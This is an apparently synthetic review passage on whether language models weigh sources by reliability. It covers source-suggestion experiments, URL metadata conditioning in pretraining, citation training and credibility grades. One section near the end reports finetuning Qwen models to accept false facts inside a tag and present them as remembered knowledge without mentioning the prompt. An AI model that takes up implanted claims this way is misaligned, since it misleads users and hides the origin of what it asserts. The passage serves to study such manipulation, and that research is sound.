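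The models were better at ranking people than at using percentages. In Qwen, a suggestion from a professor typically multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 47, one from the user's dog by 11, and one from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" by 1.6. That order is sensible, but the last number should be 1 or less. Guo and colleagues also placed suggestions from a professor or a dog inside what looked like a retrieved web page, with a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect of the suggestions but didn't eliminate it.

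Both models chose an option less often when the professor thought it was *not* the answer, so they weren't just repeating whichever letter appeared in the prompt. They can act on a direct denial, but not on the less obvious implication that an option is wrong if someone who is always wrong suggests it.

Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training may be responsible for this habit. They trained a very small network on artificial questions with two sources of advice, one informative and one useless, then rewarded it equally for following either. The network learned to follow the useless source too, though it still followed the informative one more. They don't claim that Gemma and Qwen acquired the habit this way. Both models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may handle stated accuracy better.

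### How far a good record extends

Models make much better use of a source's record when the prompt lists its past successes and failures. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) described a fictional village where two people forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. The prompt showed every forecast and outcome. One forecaster was right 18 times, and the other was right 10 times, no better than chance.

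Six models then rated the probability of various claims from 0 to 100, each time with one of the forecasters endorsing the claim. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others explained an event in the village by a natural cause, such as a fever from conditions in the goat pens, or by a spiritual one, such as a fever from the spirits of the burial ground. The table shows how many points higher a claim scored when the better forecaster endorsed it. In the last two columns, the model answered as a resident of a village where people take spirits to exist:

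| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural, as resident | Spiritual, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

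Every model used the source's record to judge its new forecasts. Five also used it to judge the source's claims about natural causes, but hardly at all for claims about spiritual ones. Llama didn't use it to judge other facts the source gave about the same river.

The low numbers for spiritual causes may simply reflect that the models found these claims too implausible for anyone's endorsement to matter, since the claims scored between 0 and 7 without one. The resident version tests this explanation, because the same claims scored between 26 and 63 there without an endorsement. The record still mattered much less for spiritual causes in the two Claude models and GPT-5, and somewhat less in DeepSeek. The difference disappeared in Qwen, so implausibility may explain Qwen's original result.

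Restricting the record in this way is reasonable, because skill at forecasting a river is little evidence of knowledge about spirits. All six models also gave the better forecaster's record less weight on natural causes when the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post. Haiku and Qwen reduced the weight as much when the forecaster credited intuition, so they may have been penalizing the lack of a checkable method.

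In another experiment, Guan attributed vague, meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the New Age statements more credible from the scientist. The models mostly found them more credible from the spiritual leader, but usually favoured the scientist when the statements used physics vocabulary. We would expect this if the models were partly judging who was likely to make such a statement, which is closer to source-conditional prediction than to judging who is right. Guan suggests that the pattern could come from pretraining text, where spiritual language usually comes from spiritual speakers, or from post-training that teaches respect for religious belief, but his experiments can't separate the two.

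### Why the results differ

The forecasters' records changed the models' ratings by tens of points, while the reliability of real news sites barely changed their answers. One reason is that the village prompt included the forecasters' records, whereas a model has to recall a news site's reputation from training and may have seen little about the less popular sites. The gap in reliability was also large and explicit in the village prompt, but two news sites may differ only slightly in how often they get a number wrong.

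Using invented sources avoids the problem of obscure outlets, but it tests only whether a model has learned which types of source are more reliable. A model can favor claims attributed to an invented civil registry over those attributed to an invented social media user without having learned anything that would help it choose between two real newspapers.

How models weigh a claim also depends on what it conflicts with. When two documents disagree about an invented subject, the model has no prior knowledge of it, so the sources may be the only relevant difference between the documents. When a claim conflicts with the model's own answer, the model can judge the claim by its plausibility and ignore its source. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in training, where how well models absorbed a claim depended far more on its plausibility than on the fame of the institutions in the documents.

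If a prompt attributes a figure to Reuters without showing the article, a model might reasonably doubt that Reuters gave it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet, or by stating that a web search had confirmed that the site made it. The results were similar, so doubt about the attribution probably doesn't explain why reliability had a weak effect in those models.

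The outside ratings are also open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* describes those from Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and focused on the English-speaking world. Combining several sets of ratings, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one rater. But a site's general rating may still be a poor guide to a particular claim. A site with misleading political coverage may copy a World Bank statistic correctly, and a model that treated it like any other site on that question would be making only a small mistake. Errors in the ratings would lower the measured correlation even for a model that judged sources perfectly, but they can't explain why models that had just rated a site, and were told to act on their rating, followed it only loosely.

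## Training with the web address in front of each document

During pretraining, developers can tell a model where each document comes from by putting the site's web address in front of the text. In several experiments, this helped models learn more from the same amount of data, but in one of them random strings worked as well as real addresses. There is very little evidence about whether the practice makes models better at rejecting popular falsehoods.

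Putting the web address first is a form of *metadata conditioning*, which means placing information about a document before its text during training. Without the address, the model has to estimate the source from the text, and this estimate is the first factor in the mixture formula. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the same formula for a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, and notes that a few sentences in Reddit's style could shift the estimate and put the model into a "Reddit mode". The address tells the model the source directly. In the earlier example of the encyclopedia and the forum, an ideal model would give the true answer a probability of 0.98 after the encyclopedia's address and 0.40 after the forum's, whatever the style of the rest of the text.

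### Control codes

Keskar and colleagues described an early version in *CTRL* (2019). They put a *control code*, a short label for the kind of text, in front of each training passage. The model learned to predict each token from the code as well as from the earlier tokens:

loss = − sum over tokens of log P(token | control code, earlier tokens)

CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it for comparison. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces three of the codes to their training data. The Wikipedia code marked English Wikipedia, and the Opinion and Thought codes marked two Reddit forums. A user who starts with one of these codes gets text that resembles its source. CTRL was designed to predict text conditional on its source, but the training loss does not favour more accurate sources.

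Web addresses divide the data much more finely than CTRL's codes, which sort it into a few dozen large groups. Many web collections already record the addresses, so adding them takes almost no work. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended trying web addresses after finding that a marker token helped a model learn repeated facts.

### Addresses first, then ordinary text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested addresses on ordinary web text. Their method, MeCo, works as follows:

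1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the text. The line contains only the domain name, which identifies the site, and not the rest of the address.
2. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model doesn't learn to predict the address. In preliminary tests, including the address in the loss made the model slightly worse.
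3. For the last 10% of training, the documents have no addresses, so that the model also works without them.

The last stage is essential. Gao and colleagues tested models on ten benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, without addresses in the prompt. A model that had seen an address before every training document averaged 50.3, compared with 55.7 for a model with ordinary training.

With the last stage, a MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data. Gao and colleagues also found gains of 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at both 3 billion and 8 billion.

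These gains are small, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary training with different data, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but two complete training runs could differ by more than that. The gains also varied by benchmark. At 1.6 billion parameters, MeCo raised the score on elementary science questions by 5.2 points but lowered the score on questions about social situations by 1.6 points.

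MeCo did not make the model better at predicting text in general. The MeCo model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model trained on the same amount of data and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor guide to benchmark scores here.

### Real and invented addresses in the prompt

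A model trained this way allows the fairer test of naming a source suggested earlier, because the cue in the prompt has the same form as the cue beside the training text. Gao and colleagues gave the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model questions with no worked examples and put one of two real addresses in front. One was the trivia site Fact Monster, and the other was a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. These are the percentages of correct answers:

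| Address in the prompt | Easier school science | Harder school science | Common sense | Elementary science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The order is what we would expect if the model had learned which site is more reliable, but it could also arise because a trivia site's address signals that a quiz answer comes next. That signal is useful when the prompt contains no examples, and the model can use it without knowing how accurate the site has been. Gao and colleagues also invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com, which can't have a record of accuracy, and chose one for each benchmark without trying alternatives. With worked examples in the prompt, these addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8.

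Researchers could separate reliability from format by comparing two quiz sites, one careful and one full of mistakes. The 4chan result doesn't settle the question either. The drop of 0.6 to 2.9 points is small, but 4chan's users probably don't hold unusual views about school science, so even a model that imitated them perfectly might not score much lower.

Addresses had a clearer effect on harmful text. Gao and colleagues had models write 4,096 short passages and scored them with a toxic-comment classifier. Starting with Wikipedia's address made both models' passages less toxic, with a larger effect for MeCo. They report that toxicity fell several-fold compared with an ordinary model without an address. Wikipedia articles contain few insults, so a model that imitates them will write fewer too. This is good evidence of source-conditional prediction, but it doesn't show that the passages were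 more accurate.

### Random strings and topic labels

To find out what the model gets from an address, Gao and colleagues replaced it with other labels and trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model again each time:

| Label before each document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
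| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the commonest 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Domain name for the commonest 0.2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| A random string for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| A topic written by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as real domain names, so the label helps even when the name has no meaning. Gao and colleagues conclude that the label's main role is to group documents.

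This result shows that the gain doesn't depend on recognizing a reputable name, but the model could still be learning which sites are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were also random strings, and their model learned to treat them differently because one of them marked correct definitions. A model could learn how reliable a site is in the same way if the same random string always stands for that site.

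The topic labels are better evidence for grouping. A topic such as "migraine advice" would put careful and careless health sites in the same group, so a model couldn't use it to tell them apart. Yet topics worked almost as well as addresses. The labels may still carry some information about reliability, because they can also describe the genre, as in "gaming forum".

Another reason to doubt that reliability explains the gain is that many sites have too few documents for a model to learn how reliable each site is. The least common 98% of sites each supply roughly 100 documents or fewer, and together they account for about 35% of the data. Replacing their addresses with "unknown" lowered the average from 56.7 to 56.3. If that difference is real, the model was also benefiting from addresses it had rarely seen.

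Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to prioritize useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, or it may better organize what it learns without tracking the quality of any group of documents. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Which labels help, and where to put them

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with other labels on a different collection, FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They labelled 90% of the documents and gave the rest an empty label, mixing the two throughout training instead of separating them into two stages. As in MeCo, the label didn't count towards the loss.

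One study tested three kinds of label: the full address, a score for educational quality, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the address helped. With it, a model reached the same benchmark average after 60 billion tokens that ordinary training reached after 100 billion. A model given both the address and a quality score ended up slightly worse than one with no labels.

Adding the address helped only when the prompt included five worked examples. The average over nine benchmarks then rose from 46.7 to 47.8. Without examples, it was 46.9, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from MeCo's two-stage schedule, which averaged 46.7 with examples and 46.2 without. They suggest that differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain the failure. The evidence that addresses help is therefore stronger than the evidence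 for any particular way of adding them.

In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the other labels had been too coarse. They replaced the three levels of quality in the data with a two-digit score from 25 to 50, and the 576 categories with short descriptions written by a language model. They also tried putting labels after the text. In that case the label counted towards the loss, so the model had to learn to predict it from what it had just read. These are the average scores with five worked examples, where ordinary training scored 46.7:

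| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 | – |

Models trained with the best labels before the text matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, while those with the best labels after the text took 80 billion. The scores above 46.7 are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than scores from single runs, but the differences are at most one point.

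The quality score is a language model's rating of how educational a page is, not whether its claims are true. A clear, well-organized lesson built on a false premise could score highly, so the gain from quality labels doesn't show that information about reliability helps.

The bottom row is harder to explain. The five tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information about its source, yet they produced about 40% of the gain from an address. Two marker tokens with nothing between them produced no gain. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the five tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, and they suggest that the model had learned to use the tokens to keep track of quality. If so, a model can infer some of the information a label provides, and the extra tokens give it somewhere to store it.

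Fan and colleagues also tested which parts of an address matter. Models trained with only the domain name scored 47.2, those with only the path after it scored 46.9, and those with only "https://" scored 46.6. The path often summarizes the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", so part of the benefit of a full address comes from knowing the topic. Training loss fell faster with full addresses, but this can be misleading, because Fan and colleagues attribute the faster drop to the model copying words from the address into its predictions.

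Addresses seem to improve source recognition. The follow-up trained probes to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, and to predict a document's topic and quality level. The probes did worst on the ordinary model in all three tasks. Models trained with addresses were among the best at recognizing authors and quality, even with no address in the input. But better source recognition did not lead directly to better benchmark scores. A model trained on exactly this skill, by producing the address after each document, scored only 46.8.

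### A medical address and a false history of medicine

An address can change what a model writes about without making it more accurate. Fan and colleagues strengthened the effect of a label in their first study by adjusting the scores the model gives to possible next tokens:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1, this is the same as putting the label in the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever difference the label makes.

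They had a model complete the phrase "Paris is known for" with different addresses. With Reddit's address, the answer was chatty. With the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model wrote that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris, rather than in Toronto and Würzburg. The address made the answer medical but not accurate. Similarly, with a label for personal blogs about fashion and γ set to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's killers objected to his taste in makeup.

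Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate continuations of history prompts from 1 to 10. With Britannica's address, the rating rose from 5.70 to 5.80 at γ = 1 and to 6.73 at γ = 1.5. A model trained without addresses improved more, from 4.88 to 5.60 and 6.45. The rating covers coherence and relevance as well as correctness, so it can't show whether the claims became more accurate.

### When the prompt is too short to reveal the source

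A model trained with addresses may be worse at inferring a document's source from its text, because the address usually identifies the source during training. This matters because users rarely supply an address. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial data in which they controlled the hidden source.

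They generated strings of symbols with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with two or three others. At each of five levels, they picked one of two sets of rules at random. This gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, which stood in for sources. In half of the training examples, labels in front of the string revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices, depending on the model. The other half had blank placeholders instead.

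They then gave each model the start of a new string, with no labels, and checked whether the completed string obeyed the rules. These are the percentages that did:

| Choices revealed in training | 1 symbol in prompt | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 20.0 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 0 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
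| All five | 0 | 0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With five symbols in the prompt, the model trained without labels was right 81% of the time, while the model trained with full labels was never right. With 25 or 50 symbols, models trained with one or three labels scored 2 to 7 points higher than the one trained with none. Full labels did not clearly help at any prompt length.

Linear probes showed a similar pattern. After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five labels identified the hidden grammar no better than chance. By 50 or 100 symbols, they did nearly as well as probes on the model trained without labels.

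Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula. Labels make it easier for a model to learn the second factor, what each source would say, but weaken the first, its ability to infer the source from the text. In the earlier example, an opening typical of the encyclopedia raised the probability of the true answer from 0.57 to 0.87. A model that has learned both sources perfectly but can't use the opening stays at 0.57. A long extract from the encyclopedia makes the source so obvious that even a model with a weak ability to infer sources can identify it, and the model then predicts better because it has learned more about what each source would say.

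One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Models trained with and without labels predicted the next symbol of real strings equally well at every position, and both had a loss of 0.887 at position 5. A model that couldn't infer the grammar should have made worse predictions there. Higuchi and colleagues report this result but don't explain it.

Their account fits the finding that addresses helped when the prompt included five worked examples but not when it included none. On real text, though, models trained with addresses lost their advantage on short prompts but did no worse than ordinarily trained models. This may be because one question in English reveals much more about its likely source than five symbols from an artificial grammar. Many people ask a chatbot a bare question, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and training with addresses seems to help least with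 such questions.

### Released models and later studies

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, has used metadata at a much larger scale. Its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes a released model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. The developers put metadata such as content type, language, domain and source in front of training documents. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they included this metadata in the loss at first and excluded it later.

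The base model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, outscoring a DeepSeek base model about three times its size. But the two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metadata. To measure that effect, StepFun would have to train a second model without the metadata.

*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to testing competing answers. It trained models on news with information about where each article came from, then asked questions whose correct answer depends on the place. Including this information in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only in the prompt. Most of the signal probably came from the web address, which can reveal both the country and the outlet. But each competing answer is correct somewhere, so the models only had to learn which answer goes with which place, without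 judging which source was right.

### TruthfulQA scores

Of the three main studies on web text, only Gao and colleagues' includes a truthfulness benchmark. TruthfulQA is one of their ten tests, and these are the scores for models with and without addresses in training:

| Training data | Parameters | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| DCLM | 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
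| DCLM | 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| DCLM | 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.6 billion | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| C4 | 1.6 billion | 32.0 | 39.5 |

DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are filtered collections of web pages. MeCo scored higher in all three comparisons at 1.6 billion parameters but lower at every other size, so there is no consistent effect.

Even the gains are hard to interpret as truthfulness, because a higher score may mean only that a model has learned less. The model trained only on documents with addresses had the highest TruthfulQA score in the table, 41.0, but its average over the ten benchmarks was by far the worst of the training schedules tested. During ordinary training, the TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2 while the average rose from 48.7 to 55.7. This fits Lin and colleagues' account of imitative falsehoods, since a model that has learned less from the web has also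 learned fewer of its myths.

Training with full addresses, which should give the most information about a source, led to a lower TruthfulQA score (35.6) than training with random strings (37.9) or topics (38.6). When Gao and colleagues put the invented address factcheckfun.com in the prompt, MeCo's score rose by 1.6 points, while the ordinary model's rose by 1.9. On this benchmark, training with addresses did not make the model respond more to an address that suggests accuracy.

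None of these studies tests whether a model prompted without an address gives the reliable sites' answer when reliable and unreliable sites disagree. Perplexity and general benchmarks don't measure this, because a model can improve on both by learning more from every site, including the inaccurate ones.

Metadata conditioning would make it easier to run the test proposed earlier, in which outlets with good and poor records publish conflicting articles about invented subjects. Since random strings worked as well as real domain names, researchers could identify each outlet by a random address and write all the articles in the same style. If the model still favored the claims of the outlet with the better record, neither style nor reputation could explain the preference.

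## Training models to cite documents and use credibility labels

Putting a web address in front of a document identifies its source, but it doesn't require the model to remember which document taught it a fact, and it doesn't show how reliable the source is. Researchers have tried to address the first problem by training models to name the document behind an answer, and the second by attaching a credibility grade to text and training models to use it. Both approaches work to some extent, but a model can correctly cite a source that is wrong, and the grades are unreliable if the process that assigns them is poor.

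### Naming the document behind an answer

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to cite the training document that contained its answer. They generated 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, such as where each person studied or worked. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and no fact appeared in more than one document. A document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

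The training had two stages:

1. They continued pretraining the model on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted in the text.
2. They finetuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.

They then tested the model on questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in the first stage.

The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the start or end of each document, the model was poor at citing the right document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas the test supplies only one fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. Its first choice of document was also right for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all questions. With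 random eight-digit identifiers, the 47.3% fell to 39.8%, so the model could learn to link facts to identifiers that gave no hint of the document's content.

The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. The copies probably give the model more practice with a fact but not with linking it to one identifier.

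Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the number of training tokens. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text than any other placement did, presumably because identifiers aren't natural language. Another method added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at the end of the document, and taught the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. This gave reasonable citations and harmed the model's predictions less, but it makes every answer longer.

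### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real text in *Cite Pretrain*. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, plus fictional documents created too recently for the model to have seen. They used each document's title as its identifier.

Their simplest method put the title after each chunk of text. In a second method, which they call active indexing, other models also wrote extra training examples. Some examples named a document and asked about its contents, while others combined facts from several documents and cited each one. The extra examples contained about seven times as many tokens as the original documents. These are the percentages of citations that were correct for the model with 7 billion parameters:

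| Training before finetuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Titles after the text | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Titles and extra examples | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Models do relatively well on Wikipedia without extra training because they can guess the title, which is usually the name of the thing in question. With the extra examples, the model cited the other kinds of document far more accurately, but at least two thirds of its citations were still wrong.

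The models had more trouble using the titles than memorizing them. In a separate test on the fictional documents, a model that had seen the texts and titles many times named 74.6% of the documents when given their full text, but only 6.0% when given its own answer to a question about them. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

A model can memorize which label goes with a text and still be unable to identify where it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly found that probes of their models' internals couldn't recover a definition's tag when the tag came first. The tag had still affected what the model learned, so a model that can't identify its sources may still have learned more from some than from others.

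### Why a correct citation can support a false answer

Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct if the document supports the claim, or if it is the document the question was based on. Neither criterion depends on whether the document is true. On the fictional documents, a model can get a perfect score by repeating made-up events and citing the documents that describe them. A model that repeats the InfoWars claim about vaccines and cites the InfoWars article has also cited its source correctly.

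A model may also cite a different document from the one it learned the fact from. In the experiment with invented people, each fact had only one source, but thousands of web pages may state the same fact, and a model could learn it from a forum and cite an encyclopedia. Neither study tests which answer a model gives when its training documents disagree, so neither shows that learning to cite makes a model favour reliable sources.

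A citation still helps a reader who can judge the source. Khalifa and colleagues also suggest reducing the drawback by training models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. But their system forces the model to choose an identifier from the training data. If only Wikipedia articles had identifiers, the model would have to cite Wikipedia even for claims it had learned elsewhere, which would make those claims look better supported than they are. The model would need the option to give no citation.

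### Marking text as good or bad

A developer can also label text by quality and ask for the better kind when using the model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with models of 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The models learned to predict the markers as well as the text:

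loss = − sum over segments of log P(marker and segment | everything before)

To use the model, they started its output with the "good" marker. In one experiment, a classifier marked toxic sentences as bad. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Other experiments used markers for personal information and for Python code that broke a style guide.

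Removing low-scoring documents from the training data also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it lowered the model's score on the main measure of capability. Markers let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. This would be useful for reliability, since a model could learn what conspiracy sites claim and still answer accurately.

The markers worked better when present throughout pretraining. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. But none of the models was fully robust. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that produced bad output, it kept finding prompts that produced worse output over ten rounds.

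The paper lists falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but none of its experiments marks text as true or false. A classifier can usually detect an insult from the sentence alone, but checking a claim requires outside evidence. Truth markers would also produce source-conditional prediction at first. It is a separate question whether the model would learn more from text marked "true" and use what it learned when no marker is present.

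### Grades on retrieved passages

Many assistants retrieve documents and read them before answering. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use a grade of high, medium or low in front of each passage. They call this *credibility-aware generation*, but their grade covers more than credibility in the sense used so far. It combines the passage's relevance to the question, its age and the reliability of its source:

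grade = min(max(relevance − floor(age / threshold), 1), source reliability)

Relevance and source reliability are each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the age threshold depends on how quickly the answer is likely to go out of date. For example, with a three-month threshold, a highly relevant article that a reliable newspaper published seven months ago drops from 3 to 1 in relevance. It therefore gets a low grade even though its source is reliable.

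To create the training data, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 with questions, graded passages and the correct answers, and had it write explanations that referred to the grades. They then finetuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on these explanations. The training grades reflected only relevance, so the models had not been finetuned to use grades based on age or source.

One test used news questions with four options, where three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models to support a wrong option. Another used questions that require facts from several documents, most of them irrelevant. These are the percentages of correct answers:

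| Model | Grades in prompt | News with fakes | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | no | 20.4 | 27.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use grades | yes | 61.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 17.9 | 31.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 21.3 | 17.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained without grades | yes | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to use grades | yes | 44.2 | 57.8 |

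Without grades, both models did worse than guessing on the news questions, presumably because they followed the fakes. Adding grades helped untrained models only on the news questions, where ChatGPT gained the most, rising from 23.1% to 40.8%.

The second-last row is a control, Llama trained on similar data without grades. It achieved most of the gain on the news questions, so much of that gain came from practice at answering questions from documents. Learning to use the grades seems to matter more for the questions that need several documents. But the control's training data also lacked the written explanations, so those explanations may account for some of the remaining gain.

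A simpler approach is to discard every passage with a low grade. ChatGPT then scored 29.1% on the news questions, less than when it saw all the passages with their grades. Pan and colleagues explain that filtering by imperfect grades can remove useful passages. That seems likely here, because removing only the fakes should have made the questions easy.

### A tag that makes models accept false claims

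The strongest evidence that a label can control what a model asserts comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which tried to make a model treat any claim inside a particular tag as something it already knew. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Before each document, they put the false fact it was based on inside the tag, and they computed the loss only on the document. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model questions.

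Their *belief rate* is stricter than the earlier measure because it counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, this rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. For example, when a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a trained model calculated the company's age as 28 and presented the date as something it remembered.

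Some of this increase came from the model no longer citing its prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the new facts 30% of the time but usually mentioned where they came from. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly learned to follow the tag. The share of its answers that followed the fact rose to about 90%, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%.

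The researchers decoded the model's activations into words to look for signs that it still represented the claims as false. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare as when the model recalled true facts. But when challenged, the model gave up the claims more easily than models finetuned on one false fact each. The effect was also weaker for facts from other sources. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

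This tag made the documents easier to predict, unlike the written warnings that models ignored. The experiment therefore supports the view that a label can control what a model asserts if training rewards the model for using the label. It doesn't show that the model can judge sources, because the tag worked just as well for falsehoods and the prompt stated the claim each time.

### Who assigns the grades

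A developer can use an automatic scorer to rate training data for toxicity or relevance, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining. But rating data for reliability requires judging what is true. Experts have rated only some websites, and a language model used as a judge may give high scores to the same popular myths that the labels are supposed to suppress.

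Labelling errors can make a model less accurate. Suppose a developer labels the encyclopedia and forum from the earlier example by reliability. If all the labels are correct, a model that imitates text labelled "reliable" gives the true answer a probability of 0.98. If the labels are wrong for 10% of the text from each source, about a fifth of the "reliable" text comes from the forum, and the probability falls to 0.86.

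Pan and colleagues measured the effect of better credibility labels by labeling only the passages needed for the answer as highly credible. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama model then improved by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three sets of questions. This is an upper limit on the gain from better labels, because these labels also show the model where the answer is.

Finer grades don't necessarily help. Untrained models did worse in 12 of 16 comparisons when scores from 0 to 9 replaced the three levels. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests AI agents on artificial websites, left out sites of medium credibility because models had trouble distinguishing them from good and bad ones in pilot experiments. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found that two-digit quality scores helped during pretraining and three levels did not. A model may need to see a scale applied to a lot of text before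 it can use small differences in score. But when Fan and colleagues combined the detailed scores with web addresses, their model did no better than one trained without labels.

### Sources with uneven records

A photography forum may be excellent on lens repair but poor on medicine, so a single grade for the whole site would be wrong for many of its pages. One solution is to grade smaller units. Korbak and colleagues found that markers on sentences or lines worked substantially better than markers on whole documents. Another is to let a passage's grade change with the question, as Pan and colleagues' method does.

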